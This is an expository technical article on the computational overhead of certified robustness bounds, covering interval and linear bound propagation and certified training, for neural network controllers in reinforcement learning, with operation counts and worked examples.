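# The run-time cost of certified robustness bounds in neural network controllers

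## What a robustness bound adds to one control step

A neural controller is a neural network that turns an observation of a physical system into a control action, or into scores from which software picks the action. The observations usually come from sensors, whose readings contain errors, and even a small error can change the action. Certified robust inference guards against this while the system is running. Besides the network's ordinary output, the computer calculates limits that the output provably cannot cross for any observation within a stated error of the measured one. Calculating these limits takes extra time whenever the controller acts.

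At each control step, the sensors deliver an observation, which is a list of numbers such as positions and velocities. The computer evaluates the network once on that list, which is called a forward pass, and gets a score for each available action or, in some designs, the action itself. It must then send an action to the motors before a deadline, because the system keeps moving and the next observation is on its way. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) adds a bound calculation before the choice of action. This calculation uses the same observation and network weights, allows for an error in the inputs, and returns a guaranteed lower limit on every score. The robot uses these limits to choose an action, so it cannot act until they are ready.

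### The forward pass and its operation count

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer by a weight matrix $W$, a bias vector $b$ and an activation function. The networks considered here use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone. For an input $x$ and a network with $m$ layers, write $h^{(0)} = x$. Each hidden layer $k = 1, \dots, m-1$ then computes

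$$z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad h^{(k)} = \max(0, z^{(k)}),$$

and the last layer gives the output $f(x) = W^{(m)} h^{(m-1)} + b^{(m)}$ without a ReLU. A neuron is active when its entry of $z^{(k)}$ is positive and inactive when that entry is negative.

Nearly all the work lies in the matrix products. A neuron in layer $k$ multiplies each of the $n_{k-1}$ values from the layer before by a weight and adds the product to a running sum that starts at the bias. One multiplication followed by one addition is a multiply-add, so a forward pass takes

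$$n_0 n_1 + n_1 n_2 + \dots + n_{m-1} n_m$$

multiply-adds, where $n_0$ is the number of inputs and $n_m$ the number of outputs.

The running example is a small collision-avoidance network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 11 outputs. Its hidden and output layers are the same size as those of the network that Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) trained in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to steer a simulated vehicle past another moving agent. The outputs are scores for 11 changes of heading, evenly spaced from 30 degrees to one side to 30 degrees to the other. A forward pass takes 10 × 64 = 640 multiply-adds in the first layer, 64 × 64 = 4,096 in the second and 64 × 11 = 704 in the last, or 5,440 in total, plus 128 comparisons with zero for the ReLUs. The matrix between the two hidden layers accounts for three quarters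 of the multiply-adds. If both hidden layers had 128 neurons, the total would be 19,072, about three and a half times as many.

### Perturbation sets and certified bounds

The perturbation set contains every input within a stated error of the observed one. In the simplest case it is a box, where each input $x_i$ may differ from its observed value by at most $\epsilon_i$. More generally it is a norm ball of radius $\epsilon$, whose shape depends on the distance measure. Research on image classifiers usually uses a single error for all inputs, since all pixels share a scale. Everett and colleagues allow a separate error for each input, because a controller's inputs mix metres with metres per second and some are exact. In their collision-avoidance task, only the two coordinates of the other agent's position have an error.

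The size of the set is a modelling choice, and the guarantee covers only errors inside the set. If a sensor has Gaussian noise, no bounded set contains every possible error. Everett and colleagues suggest doubling the standard deviation from the sensor's datasheet, which covers about 95 per cent of the errors in one coordinate.

A certified lower bound on output $j$ is a number $l_j$ with $l_j \le f_j(x)$ for every $x$ in the perturbation set, and a certified upper bound $u_j$ satisfies the reverse inequality. A bound is tight when it is close to the true worst case. A loose bound is still correct, but it may be useless. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes certified bounds from CLEVER, a statistical estimate of the size of error that a classifier can tolerate. CLEVER came close to the true value in the paper's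 experiments, but it comes without proof, so it could overstate the tolerance in a particular case.

The scores in the running example are Q-values. An action's Q-value is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the controller can expect on average if it takes that action in the current state. The network estimates a Q-value for each action, and an ordinary controller takes the action with the highest estimate.

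### Why testing many inputs is not enough

An alternative is to run the network on many perturbed observations and keep the lowest score for each action. The true minimum can be no higher than that score, but it may be lower somewhere between the tested points. Sälzer and Lange (2022) write in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that testing and adversarial attacks (deliberate searches for harmful inputs) "cannot guarantee the absence of errors".

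Testing the corners of the box does not fix this. The two-neuron network $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$ computes the absolute value of $x$. On the interval from −1 to 1, it outputs 1 at both ends, but its minimum is 0, in the middle. Testing a grid of points still leaves gaps between them, and the computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten values for each of 10 inputs, the example network needs ten billion forward passes, or about 5.4 × 10¹³ multiply-adds. Covering the gaps would require a proven limit on how fast the output can change.

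Testing gives a guarantee when the perturbation set is finite and small. Everett and colleagues tested this way in the video game Pong, where the only error was a vertical shift of the ball by a whole number of pixels. For an error of up to $\epsilon$ pixels, they ran the network on all $\epsilon + 1$ possible images to find the exact worst case. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so their possible values cannot all be tested.

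### Why the exact worst case is hard to compute

In principle, a finite calculation can find the exact worst case. Once each hidden neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the network reduces to a linear function, and linear programming can find its minimum over the part of the box where that pattern holds. The lowest of these minima across all patterns is the exact worst case. But this is impractical for 128 hidden neurons, which have 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) patterns.

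Most patterns never occur, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of linear pieces as at most of the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$, for $\ell$ layers, $n$ neurons in each hidden layer and $d$ inputs. Ignoring constant factors, this is 64²⁰ for the example network, which is still about 10³⁶. If only two of the 10 inputs carry an error, $d$ is 2 and the number falls to 64⁴, or roughly 17 million. The run time of an exact method therefore depends heavily on the number of uncertain inputs. Froese and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do much better than enumerating the pieces, provided that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how hard logical satisfiability problems are, holds.

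A robustness bound concerns whether any input in the perturbation set pushes an output past a given threshold. For ReLU networks, deciding this is NP-complete. One forward pass is enough to check a proposed input, but a method that always decided the question in time polynomial in the size of the network would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time, which most computer scientists doubt is possible. Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness result in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange later found and repaired gaps in the proof.

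Their construction for networks with a single hidden layer shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts from a logical formula with $n$ true-or-false variables, made up of clauses of three terms each, and gives the network one input between 0 and 1 per variable. Two neurons per variable compute the input's distance from one half, which reaches its maximum of one half only when the input is 0 or 1. One more neuron per clause outputs 1 when all three terms of the clause are false and 0 when at least one is true. The network adds up the distances and subtracts the clause outputs, so its output can reach $n/2$ only if some assignment satisfies every clause. Computing the exact maximum over the box would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, a standard hard problem in NP. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove NP-completeness even for networks with at most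 four neurons per layer, if the number of layers may grow.

Computing an approximate answer is also hard. Froese and colleagues show that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Weng and colleagues study the smallest input error that changes a classifier's decision, measuring error as the sum of the changes to all inputs. They show that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about $\ln n$ of this smallest error, where $n$ is the number of neurons. A fast method can still return certified bounds, but under the usual assumption that P and NP differ, it cannot guarantee reasonably tight bounds on every network.

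All of these theorems concern the worst case over networks. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that the problem stays hard after small random changes to every weight, so the hardness does not depend on precisely chosen weights. He does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange also note that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. A small perturbation set makes verification easier for the same reason. Many neurons then stay active, or stay inactive, over the whole set, and only the unstable ones, whose input can take either sign, double the number of patterns. With no unstable neurons, the network is linear on the set and the exact bound takes little computation.

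Everett and colleagues judged exact bounds infeasible in real time for many robotics tasks. Such judgements drew on early experience like a 2017 case, cited by Weng and colleagues, in which Reluplex, an exact solver, could take a few hours on one data point for a network with 300 hidden neurons. Solvers have improved since then, though Soltanalian notes that difficulty still varies substantially from benchmark to benchmark. NP-completeness alone does not rule out an exact method for a 128-neuron network. But a controller has a fixed deadline, and an exact method's running time can jump from one observation to the next.

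### Three uses of a bound at run time

The first use of the bounds is to choose the action with the highest guaranteed Q-value. Suppose the network gives two actions Q-values of 0.80 and 0.70, with certified lower bounds of 0.35 and 0.55. An ordinary controller takes the first action. A robust one takes the second, because its Q-value cannot fall below 0.55 anywhere in the perturbation set. The CARRL algorithm of Everett and colleagues uses this rule, which requires 11 lower bounds per step in the example network. If the controller also computes upper bounds, it can bound the possible loss. In the unknown true state, the chosen action's Q-value is below the best available one by at most the highest upper bound minus the chosen action's lower bound. Loose bounds still lead to the right choice as long as the right action has the highest lower bound. However, the guarantee covers only the network's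 Q-values, which are approximations, so it does not ensure a good outcome if training has left them wrong.

A bound can also serve as a warning. The controller keeps its ordinary action $a$, and the computer flags it as sensitive unless $l_a$ exceeds the upper bounds of all other actions. Bounding the differences $f_a(x) - f_j(x)$ directly gives a tighter test, because the same error affects both scores. The example network then needs 10 lower bounds per step. If the test fails, either the action is sensitive or the bounds are too loose to show that it isn't. Everett and colleagues object that a flag doesn't solve the main problem, because the robot must still do something. This objection is weaker when the robot has a safe fallback, such as braking. A warning may also be useful just after the action, whereas a bound used to select the action must be ready before it.

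Predicting where the system can go requires a model of its motion as well as the network. The computer bounds the actions the controller could take, feeds those bounds into the model, and obtains a set that contains every possible next state. It can then repeat the calculation from that set. Bournez and colleagues describe the states reachable after $k$ steps as those produced by applying $N$ to the starting set $k$ times, where $N$ is one step of the controller and system together. Looking $k$ steps ahead this way takes roughly $k$ rounds of bound calculation inside a single control step, and an overestimate in one round enlarges the starting set of the next.

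### The cost that recurs at every step

Engineers also compute bounds before a controller runs. Some training methods compute them on the training examples to produce networks that are easier to certify, and an offline check may take hours for a single property. This work is done once, on any available computer. At run time, the perturbation set is centred on the current observation, which isn't known in advance, so the bounds must be recomputed at every step, often on the robot's own processor. At ten steps per second, that is 36,000 calculations an hour. Lütjens and colleagues add their bounds to a network that has already finished ordinary training, so all of their bound computation happens during operation.

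The overhead ratio measures this recurring cost:

$$\text{overhead ratio} = \frac{\text{cost of inference with bounds}}{\text{cost of a forward pass alone}}.$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that the bounds added no operations or time. If they took 16,320 multiply-adds on top of the example network's 5,440, the ratio would be 4. The ratio can be calculated from operations or time, and the two results may differ. The operation count is the same on every machine. Measured time also includes fixed overhead, such as starting a library routine, which can take longer than the arithmetic in a network this small. A processor that handles all 11 actions in parallel may also finish sooner than expected from the operation count.

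## Interval bounds and their cost of about two forward passes

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. It starts from the edges of the perturbation set and ends with certified bounds on the Q-values. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, rank it as the fastest and loosest of the main bound-propagation methods.

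### One layer in two forms

Take a layer $z = Wh + b$ in which each input $h_j$ lies between a lower value $\underline{h}_j$ and an upper value $\overline{h}_j$. An output is smallest when every input with a positive weight takes its lower value and every input with a negative weight takes its upper value. Write $W^+$ for the matrix that keeps the positive weights and has zeros elsewhere, and $W^-$ for the one that keeps the negative weights. Then

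$$\underline{z} = W^+ \underline{h} + W^- \overline{h} + b, \qquad \overline{z} = W^+ \overline{h} + W^- \underline{h} + b.$$

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use an equivalent form that needs fewer matrix products. It describes each interval by its centre $\mu = (\overline{h} + \underline{h})/2$ and its radius $r = (\overline{h} - \underline{h})/2$:

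$$\mu_z = W\mu + b, \qquad r_z = |W|\, r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The bounds are $\mu_z - r_z$ and $\mu_z + r_z$, the same numbers as before.

A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so applying the ReLU to the lower and upper values gives the new interval, from $\max(0, \underline{z})$ to $\max(0, \overline{z})$. An active neuron keeps its interval, an inactive one gets zero for both values, and an unstable one gets the interval from 0 to $\overline{z}$. The computer then converts the intervals back to centres and radii for the next layer.

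### Counting the operations

In the centre and radius form, each layer takes two matrix-vector products, one with $W$ and one with $|W|$. The bounds therefore take twice as many multiply-adds as a forward pass, for any number of layers and any width. Computing them takes 10,880 multiply-adds for the example network. With 128 neurons in each hidden layer, it takes 38,144, compared with 19,072 for a forward pass. The conversions and ReLUs add about eight simple operations per hidden neuron, or roughly 1,000 in the example. Their share of the total shrinks in wider networks, because the number of weights between two hidden layers grows with the square of the width.

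The form with $W^+$ and $W^-$ takes four matrix-vector products if the computer treats both matrices as full, and half of the multiplications are by zero. Code that uses the sign of each weight to choose between the lower and upper input bounds avoids these multiplications, but it has to make that choice for every weight.

Computing the interval bounds does not also produce the network's ordinary output. If the box is centred on the observation, the first layer's $\mu_z$ equals the ordinary $z$, but the two computations diverge at the first unstable neuron. CARRL, the algorithm of Everett and colleagues, picks the action with the highest lower bound, so it does not need the ordinary Q-values. A warning system that keeps the ordinary action does need them, which brings the total to three passes. *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues,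 2021) counts this way when it says that training with interval bounds takes three times the computation of standard training.

| Calculation for the example network | Multiply-adds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass alone | 5,440 | 1 |
| Intervals, centre and radius | 10,880 | 2 |
| The same, with the first radius stored in advance | 10,240 | 1.9 |
| Intervals and ordinary Q-values, sharing the first layer's centre | 15,680 | 2.9 |
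| Intervals from four full matrix products | 21,760 | 4 |

Some of this work can be done before the controller starts. The matrices $|W|$ depend only on the weights, so an engineer can compute and store them in advance, which doubles the memory needed for weights. If the stated error is the same at every step, the first layer's radius $|W^{(1)}|\epsilon$, a list of 64 numbers, is also fixed. From the first ReLU onwards, the radii depend on which neurons are unstable around the current observation, so the computer must recalculate them at each step.

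### The loss of dependence

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to work by hand. Let the observation be $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ with an error of up to 0.5 in each, so both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The network is

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad f = \max(0, z_1) - \max(0, z_2).$$

The first layer's centres are 2 and 0, and both radii are 1, so $z_1$ lies between 1 and 3 and $z_2$ between −1 and 1. The ReLUs leave the first interval unchanged and raise the lower end of the second to 0. The output therefore lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 3 − 0 = 3. An ordinary forward pass gives 2, while the centre of the output interval is 1.5.

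The true range is 1 to 3. The formula for $f$ simplifies to $x_2$ plus the smaller of the two inputs, so $f$ cannot be less than 0.5 + 0.5. An output of 0 would require the first neuron to be at its minimum, where $x_1 = 0.5$, and the second to be at its maximum, where $x_1 = 1.5$, but $x_1$ cannot have both values at once. The interval calculation includes this combination because it stores a separate range for each neuron and does not track how the neurons vary together.

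Interval bounds can be loose even when the ReLUs have no effect. If we add 1 to $z_2$, both neurons stay active over the whole box, so the network is linear there. Its output is $2x_2 - 1$, since $x_1$ cancels, and its true range is 0 to 2. Interval bounds give −1 to 3, which is twice as wide. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for both widths in linear networks. The true radius of the output is $|W^{(m)} \cdots W^{(1)}|\,\epsilon$, and the interval radius is $|W^{(m)}| \cdots |W^{(1)}|\,\epsilon$. Interval bounds take absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so terms of opposite sign can no longer cancel.

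Interval bounds can be too loose to certify a controller that is safe. Mao and colleagues give the example of a small classifier whose decision is safe over the whole input box. The rival class's score minus the chosen class's score never exceeds −0.3, but interval bounds show only that it is at most 0.6, which is not enough to prove the decision safe.

Bounding the difference $f_a - f_j$ directly, as in the warning test, preserves the dependence between the two outputs in the last layer. Gowal and colleagues' method subtracts one action's row of final weights from the other's and bounds the result over the last hidden layer's box. Checking one action of the example network against the other ten takes 1,280 multiply-adds in the last layer, slightly fewer than the 1,408 needed to bound all 11 separately. The weight differences for all 55 pairs of actions can be computed beforehand and stored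 in a small table. In Gowal and colleagues' image experiments, bounding the differences directly gave a small but consistent improvement.

### Looseness and depth

At each layer, the interval method encloses the image of an already oversized box in another box, so the errors multiply. Mao and colleagues prove that in linear networks with random initial weights, the ratio of the true radius to the interval radius falls exponentially with depth and polynomially with width. A rough calculation shows why. A sum of 64 terms with random signs mostly cancels, so its typical size is about 8 times that of one term, while the sum of the absolute values is about 64 times that of one term. For Gaussian weights, each hidden layer of 64 neurons therefore widens the interval by an unnecessary factor of about 6, or around 40 for two hidden layers and 260 for three.

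ReLU networks behave similarly before training. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) tracks the average interval width at each layer of an untrained convolutional network. With the usual initial weights, the intervals explode, especially in wide layers. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, training barely tightened the interval bounds when the loss didn't include them. Le and colleagues warn that on deep networks the bounds often become vacuous, meaning too wide to prove anything useful.

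Interval bounds for a deeper network still take only about as much computation as two forward passes, but they are looser. Linear bounds preserve part of the dependence between neurons, but they take more computation. The alternative is to change the network so that its interval bounds are tighter.

### Certified training

Certified training puts the bounds into the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Gowal and colleagues did this for image classifiers. For each training image, they computed the ordinary class scores $z$ and a worst-case list $\hat{z}(\epsilon)$, which contains the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. The loss is

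$$L = \kappa\, \ell(z, y) + (1 - \kappa)\, \ell(\hat{z}(\epsilon), y),$$

where $y$ is the correct class, $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $\kappa$ sets the balance. Training starts with $\kappa = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$, which is ordinary training. It then slowly lowers $\kappa$ to one half and raises $\epsilon$ to its target. Skipping the gradual increase in $\epsilon$ made the results worse.

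Wide intervals raise the loss, so training moves the weights towards values that keep the intervals narrow. On networks trained this way, Gowal and colleagues compared interval bounds, which take about two forward passes to compute, with an exact solver that had up to ten minutes per image and fell back on a looser method if it ran out of time. The two gave similar limits on the worst-case error rate in two of the tests. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, with a pixel error of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit was 8.21 per cent with interval bounds and 8.05 per cent with the solver. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, with a pixel error of 8/255, the figures were 68.44 and 67.96 per cent. The gap was wider at 2/255, with figures of 55.88 and 49.98 per cent.

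Interval bounds add a modest amount of computation to training. For a small MNIST network on a Titan Xp GPU, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with interval bounds and 1.5 seconds without them.

The loss of accuracy from interval training is a bigger drawback than the run time of the bounds. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the interval-trained network misclassified 84 per cent of unperturbed images, compared with 49 per cent for ordinary training. Mao and colleagues trace the loss to the signs of the weights. Interval bounds are exact for a two-layer linear network only if all the paths from a given input to a given output change that output in the same direction. In a network with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, at most 127 of the 4,096 input-to-output signs can then be chosen freely, and these determine the rest. Training doesn't have to make the bounds exact,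 but the closer it gets, the fewer functions the network can represent.

### RADIAL-RL: certified training for policies

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, brought this approach to policies, the rules by which a controller chooses actions. Their framework, RADIAL-RL, adds a penalty based on interval bounds to the usual reinforcement learning loss. In the version for Q-values, the penalty for an observation at which the controller took action $a$ is

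$$\sum_j D_j \max\!\left(0,\; u_j - l_a + \tfrac{1}{2} D_j\right), \qquad D_j = \max(0,\, Q_a - Q_j),$$

where $l_a$ is the certified lower bound on the chosen action's Q-value and $u_j$ is the upper bound on that of action $j$. The penalty is positive when the two intervals overlap or nearly do. Multiplying by $D_j$ makes it small if the actions are almost equally good, since a switch between them would do little harm. Suppose the Q-values are 0.80 and 0.70, the first action's lower bound is 0.35 and the second's upper bound is 0.85. The penalty is then 0.10 × (0.85 − 0.35 + 0.05) = 0.055.

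The main test used four Atari games, in which the policy takes the screen as input. The attack searched for a harmful change of at most 1/255 in each pixel, roughly one step of brightness. The last column shows the action certification rate, the share of steps at which the bounds prove that no change of that size can alter the action.

| Game | Ordinary DQN: reward without / under attack | RADIAL-DQN: reward without / under attack | Certified actions, RADIAL-DQN |
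|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 1,325.5 / 29.5 | 1,349.5 / 1,349.5 | 98.1% |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0 | 33.2 / 33.4 | 99.8% |
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 89.4% |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 / 0 | 44,495 / 44,445 | 99.4% |

For the standard deep Q-network (DQN), the certification rate was zero in all four games. Computing bounds at run time would have been useless for that policy but useful on most steps for the robust one. Training the robust policy took 17 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN, an earlier robust method, on the same hardware.

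Oikarinen and colleagues found little or no loss of reward in these games, but there were losses in other tasks. In ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, the robust policy scored 7 per cent less than the ordinary one on Fruitbot's training levels, 14 per cent less on CoinRun's and 24 per cent less on Jumper's. On new levels, the two policies tied in Fruitbot and CoinRun, and the robust one scored 9 per cent less in Jumper. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions, the robust policy's reward without an attack was 4,724, about 15 per cent below the ordinary policy's 5,566, and it earned more than the ordinary policy only under the strongest attack tested.

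### WocaR-RL and rewards further ahead

A certified action can still lead to a dangerous state. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both are safe without interference, but a slight change of action near the bomb can be fatal. Bounds on the current step's Q-values don't capture this danger because they don't account for the effects of later attacks.

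Their method, WocaR-RL, uses bounds on the policy network to list every action that a perturbed observation could trigger. The list may contain some actions that no perturbation can trigger, but it misses none. A second network, the worst-attack critic, then learns to estimate the lowest future reward. Its training target for a step with reward $r$ is

$$r + \gamma \min_{a'} \underline{Q}(s', a'),$$

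where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, $\underline{Q}$ is the critic's own estimate, and $a'$ ranges over the listed actions in the next state $s'$. Training steers the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. It also penalises changes of action under perturbation, most heavily in states where the best and worst actions have very different Q-values.

The bounds come from auto_LiRPA, a software library for computing linear bounds for almost any network, which Xu, Shi and colleagues presented in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020). Liang and colleagues put the cost of computing the bounds at a constant multiple of the cost of evaluating the policy. Training on the Atari games took about 18 hours in total, compared with 17 for RADIAL-DQN.

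In BankHeist, WocaR-DQN earned 754 against an attacker that used reinforcement learning and could change pixels by up to 3/255, compared with 508 for RADIAL-DQN and 102 for an ordinary DQN. Without an attack, it earned 1,220, 7 per cent less than the ordinary DQN's 1,308. These scores are hard to compare across papers, since Liang and colleagues measured 1,178 for RADIAL-DQN without an attack, well below the 1,349.5 that Oikarinen and colleagues reported. Although the bounds behind the list of actions are certified, the critic is a trained network whose estimate of the worst case can be wrong.

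Both methods protect against small independent changes to each input. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) tested policies from RADIAL and SA-DDQN, a closely related method, under changes in brightness, contrast and rotation, and found that ordinary policies were more robust to them. Oikarinen and colleagues had already listed such changes as a limitation of their work. The result matters less for a controller that reads positions and velocities than for one that uses a camera, but it shows that increasing robustness inside the perturbation set may reduce robustness outside it.

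### Later work

Later researchers kept the interval loss but changed other parts of the training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) adds a staged training schedule to RADIAL-DQN. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) uses interval bounds on Q-values to train a policy that protects a radio link from jamming when its measurements contain bounded errors. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) instead trains policies for certificates based on random sampling, and it covers only discrete actions.

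Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the leading certified training methods for image classifiers still rely on interval bounds, and that the resulting networks generally remain far less accurate on unperturbed images than ordinary networks. After tuning the competing methods with the same automatic procedure, they found that recent progress was smaller than the original papers had suggested, especially for larger perturbations.

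### What training leaves for run time

A policy trained with RADIAL-RL or WocaR-RL has the same layers as an ordinary one, so running it takes one forward pass (an overhead ratio of 1). It produces an action without a certificate. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defense" because the training gives no guarantee for data the network hasn't seen. Boopathy and colleagues likewise point out that a guarantee for a new input requires running a certifier on that input.

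In Pong, RADIAL-DQN's action was provably stable at 89.4 per cent of steps. Training made the bounds useful, but the controller must still compute them as it runs to identify the roughly one step in nine without a proof. For a network of the example's size, these two extra passes take 10,880 multiply-adds per step, or 15,680 with the ordinary Q-values.

Boopathy and colleagues' method, SingleProp, needs only one extra pass. It carries a single half-width per neuron and assumes that the neuron's ordinary value lies at the centre of its interval. The resulting approximation is accurate enough to guide training but cannot serve as a certified bound at run time.

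Several newer training methods for classifiers, such as SABR, propagate a box smaller than the perturbation set during training, which preserves more accuracy but tightens the intervals less. Researchers then measure the certified accuracy of these networks with exact verifiers, which would be too slow for a control loop. A controller trained this way might be as robust as one trained with the older loss of Gowal and colleagues, but interval bounds could prove its robustness at fewer steps. If the certificate has to come from two forward passes, the older loss may therefore be the better choice despite its lower accuracy. This is an inference from image classifiers, and a controller with ten inputs may behave differently.

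## Linear bounds and how their cost grows with the network

Linear bound propagation keeps part of the dependence between neurons that interval bounds lose. It encloses each output between two linear functions of the input, and a short formula gives the minimum and maximum of each function over the perturbation set. Weng and colleagues introduced Fast-Lin, which works this way, as do its close relatives CROWN and DeepPoly. Everett and colleagues built CARRL on Fast-Lin, which they expected newer bounds could easily replace.

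### Two lines around an unstable neuron

A stable neuron needs no approximation, because it either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero. An unstable neuron has an input $z$ that ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, so its graph has a bend at zero. Two lines enclose it:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The graph never rises above this line, and any lower line would pass below one of the ends. The other line passes through the bend and can have any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 without rising above the graph.

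Fast-Lin sets $\alpha = u/(u-l)$, which makes the two lines parallel. For $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, the slope is 0.75, and the lines are $0.75z$ and $0.75z + 0.75$. At any given input, these lines bound the neuron's output to within 0.75, while the interval method gives only the range from 0 to 3.

### Fast-Lin, layer by layer

The lines depend on $l$ and $u$, so Fast-Lin has to bound each layer before it can approximate that layer's ReLUs. The first layer is easy, because $z^{(1)} = W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}$ is already a linear function of the input. Over a norm ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the observation $x_0$, a linear function $a \cdot x$ has the minimum

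$$\min_{\|x - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon} a \cdot x = a \cdot x_0 - \epsilon \|a\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

and the maximum has a plus sign instead. The norm with index $q$ is the dual of the norm that defines the ball. For a box, $p$ is infinite and $q$ is 1, so $\|a\|_q$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. Each input moves by its full error in whichever direction lowers the total. If the inputs have separate errors, the subtracted term becomes $\sum_i \epsilon_i |a_i|$, and inputs without an error drop out of it.

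Every later layer needs a backward pass, in which the computer rewrites the layer's values in terms of earlier and earlier layers. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, give a clear account of the procedure for CROWN, and Fast-Lin follows the same steps. To find upper bounds for layer $k$, the computer starts with $A = W^{(k)}$ and $d = b^{(k)}$, so that $z^{(k)} = A h^{(k-1)} + d$. It then repeats two steps:

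1. It replaces each ReLU output by one of its lines. A positive coefficient in $A$ takes the upper line and a negative one takes the lower line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. This rescales the entries of $A$ by the slopes and adds constants to $d$.
2. It substitutes the formula for the layer before, $z^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}$. The new coefficients are $A W^{(\ell)}$, and $A b^{(\ell)}$ goes into $d$.

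Once the bounds depend only on the input $x$, the dual norm formula gives a number for each row. Lower bounds are computed the same way, with the two lines swapped. These numbers are the $l$ and $u$ of layer $k$, which determine the lines for the backward pass of layer $k+1$. Fast-Lin's lines are parallel, so its lower and upper bounds share the same matrix $A$ and differ only in their constants.

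The two-neuron network from the interval calculation shows the gain. Its output is $\max(0, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, and both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The first neuron is active. The second has an input between −1 and 1, so its lines are $\tfrac12 z$ and $\tfrac12 z + \tfrac12$. The network subtracts the second neuron, so the lower bound on the output uses its upper line:

$$f(x) \;\ge\; (x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac12 (x_1 - x_2) - \tfrac12 \;=\; \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac32 x_2 - \tfrac12.$$

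At the centre of the box this equals 1.5. The absolute coefficients add up to 2, so it varies by at most 1 in either direction across the box. The lower bound is therefore 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the upper bound, which also includes the error of 0.5, is 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 3. Intervals gave 0 to 3 and the true range is 1 to 3, so linear bounds remove half of the slack. When 1 is added to the second neuron's input, no neuron is unstable, and linear bounds give the exact range of 0 to 2, where intervals gave −1 to 3.

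Weng and colleagues point out that Wong and Kolter derived the same layer bounds from linear programming theory. As with intervals, the computer can also bound the difference between two actions' scores directly.

### How CROWN and DeepPoly choose the lower line

CROWN keeps Fast-Lin's upper line but adapts the slope of the lower one to each neuron. It minimises the area between the two lines, which is

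$$\frac{u-l}{2}\,\bigl(u - \alpha(u + l)\bigr).$$

If $u$ is larger than $-l$, the area shrinks as $\alpha$ grows, so the best slope is 1. If $u$ is smaller, the best slope is 0. For $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, CROWN's slope of 1 gives an area of 2, while Fast-Lin's parallel line gives an area of 3. DeepPoly comes from abstract interpretation, a theory for proving properties of programs, but *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) treats it as equivalent to CROWN.

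The adaptive slope makes the calculation longer because the two lines are no longer parallel. The lower and upper bounds of a hidden layer therefore need separate coefficient matrices, which doubles the number of matrix products for that layer.

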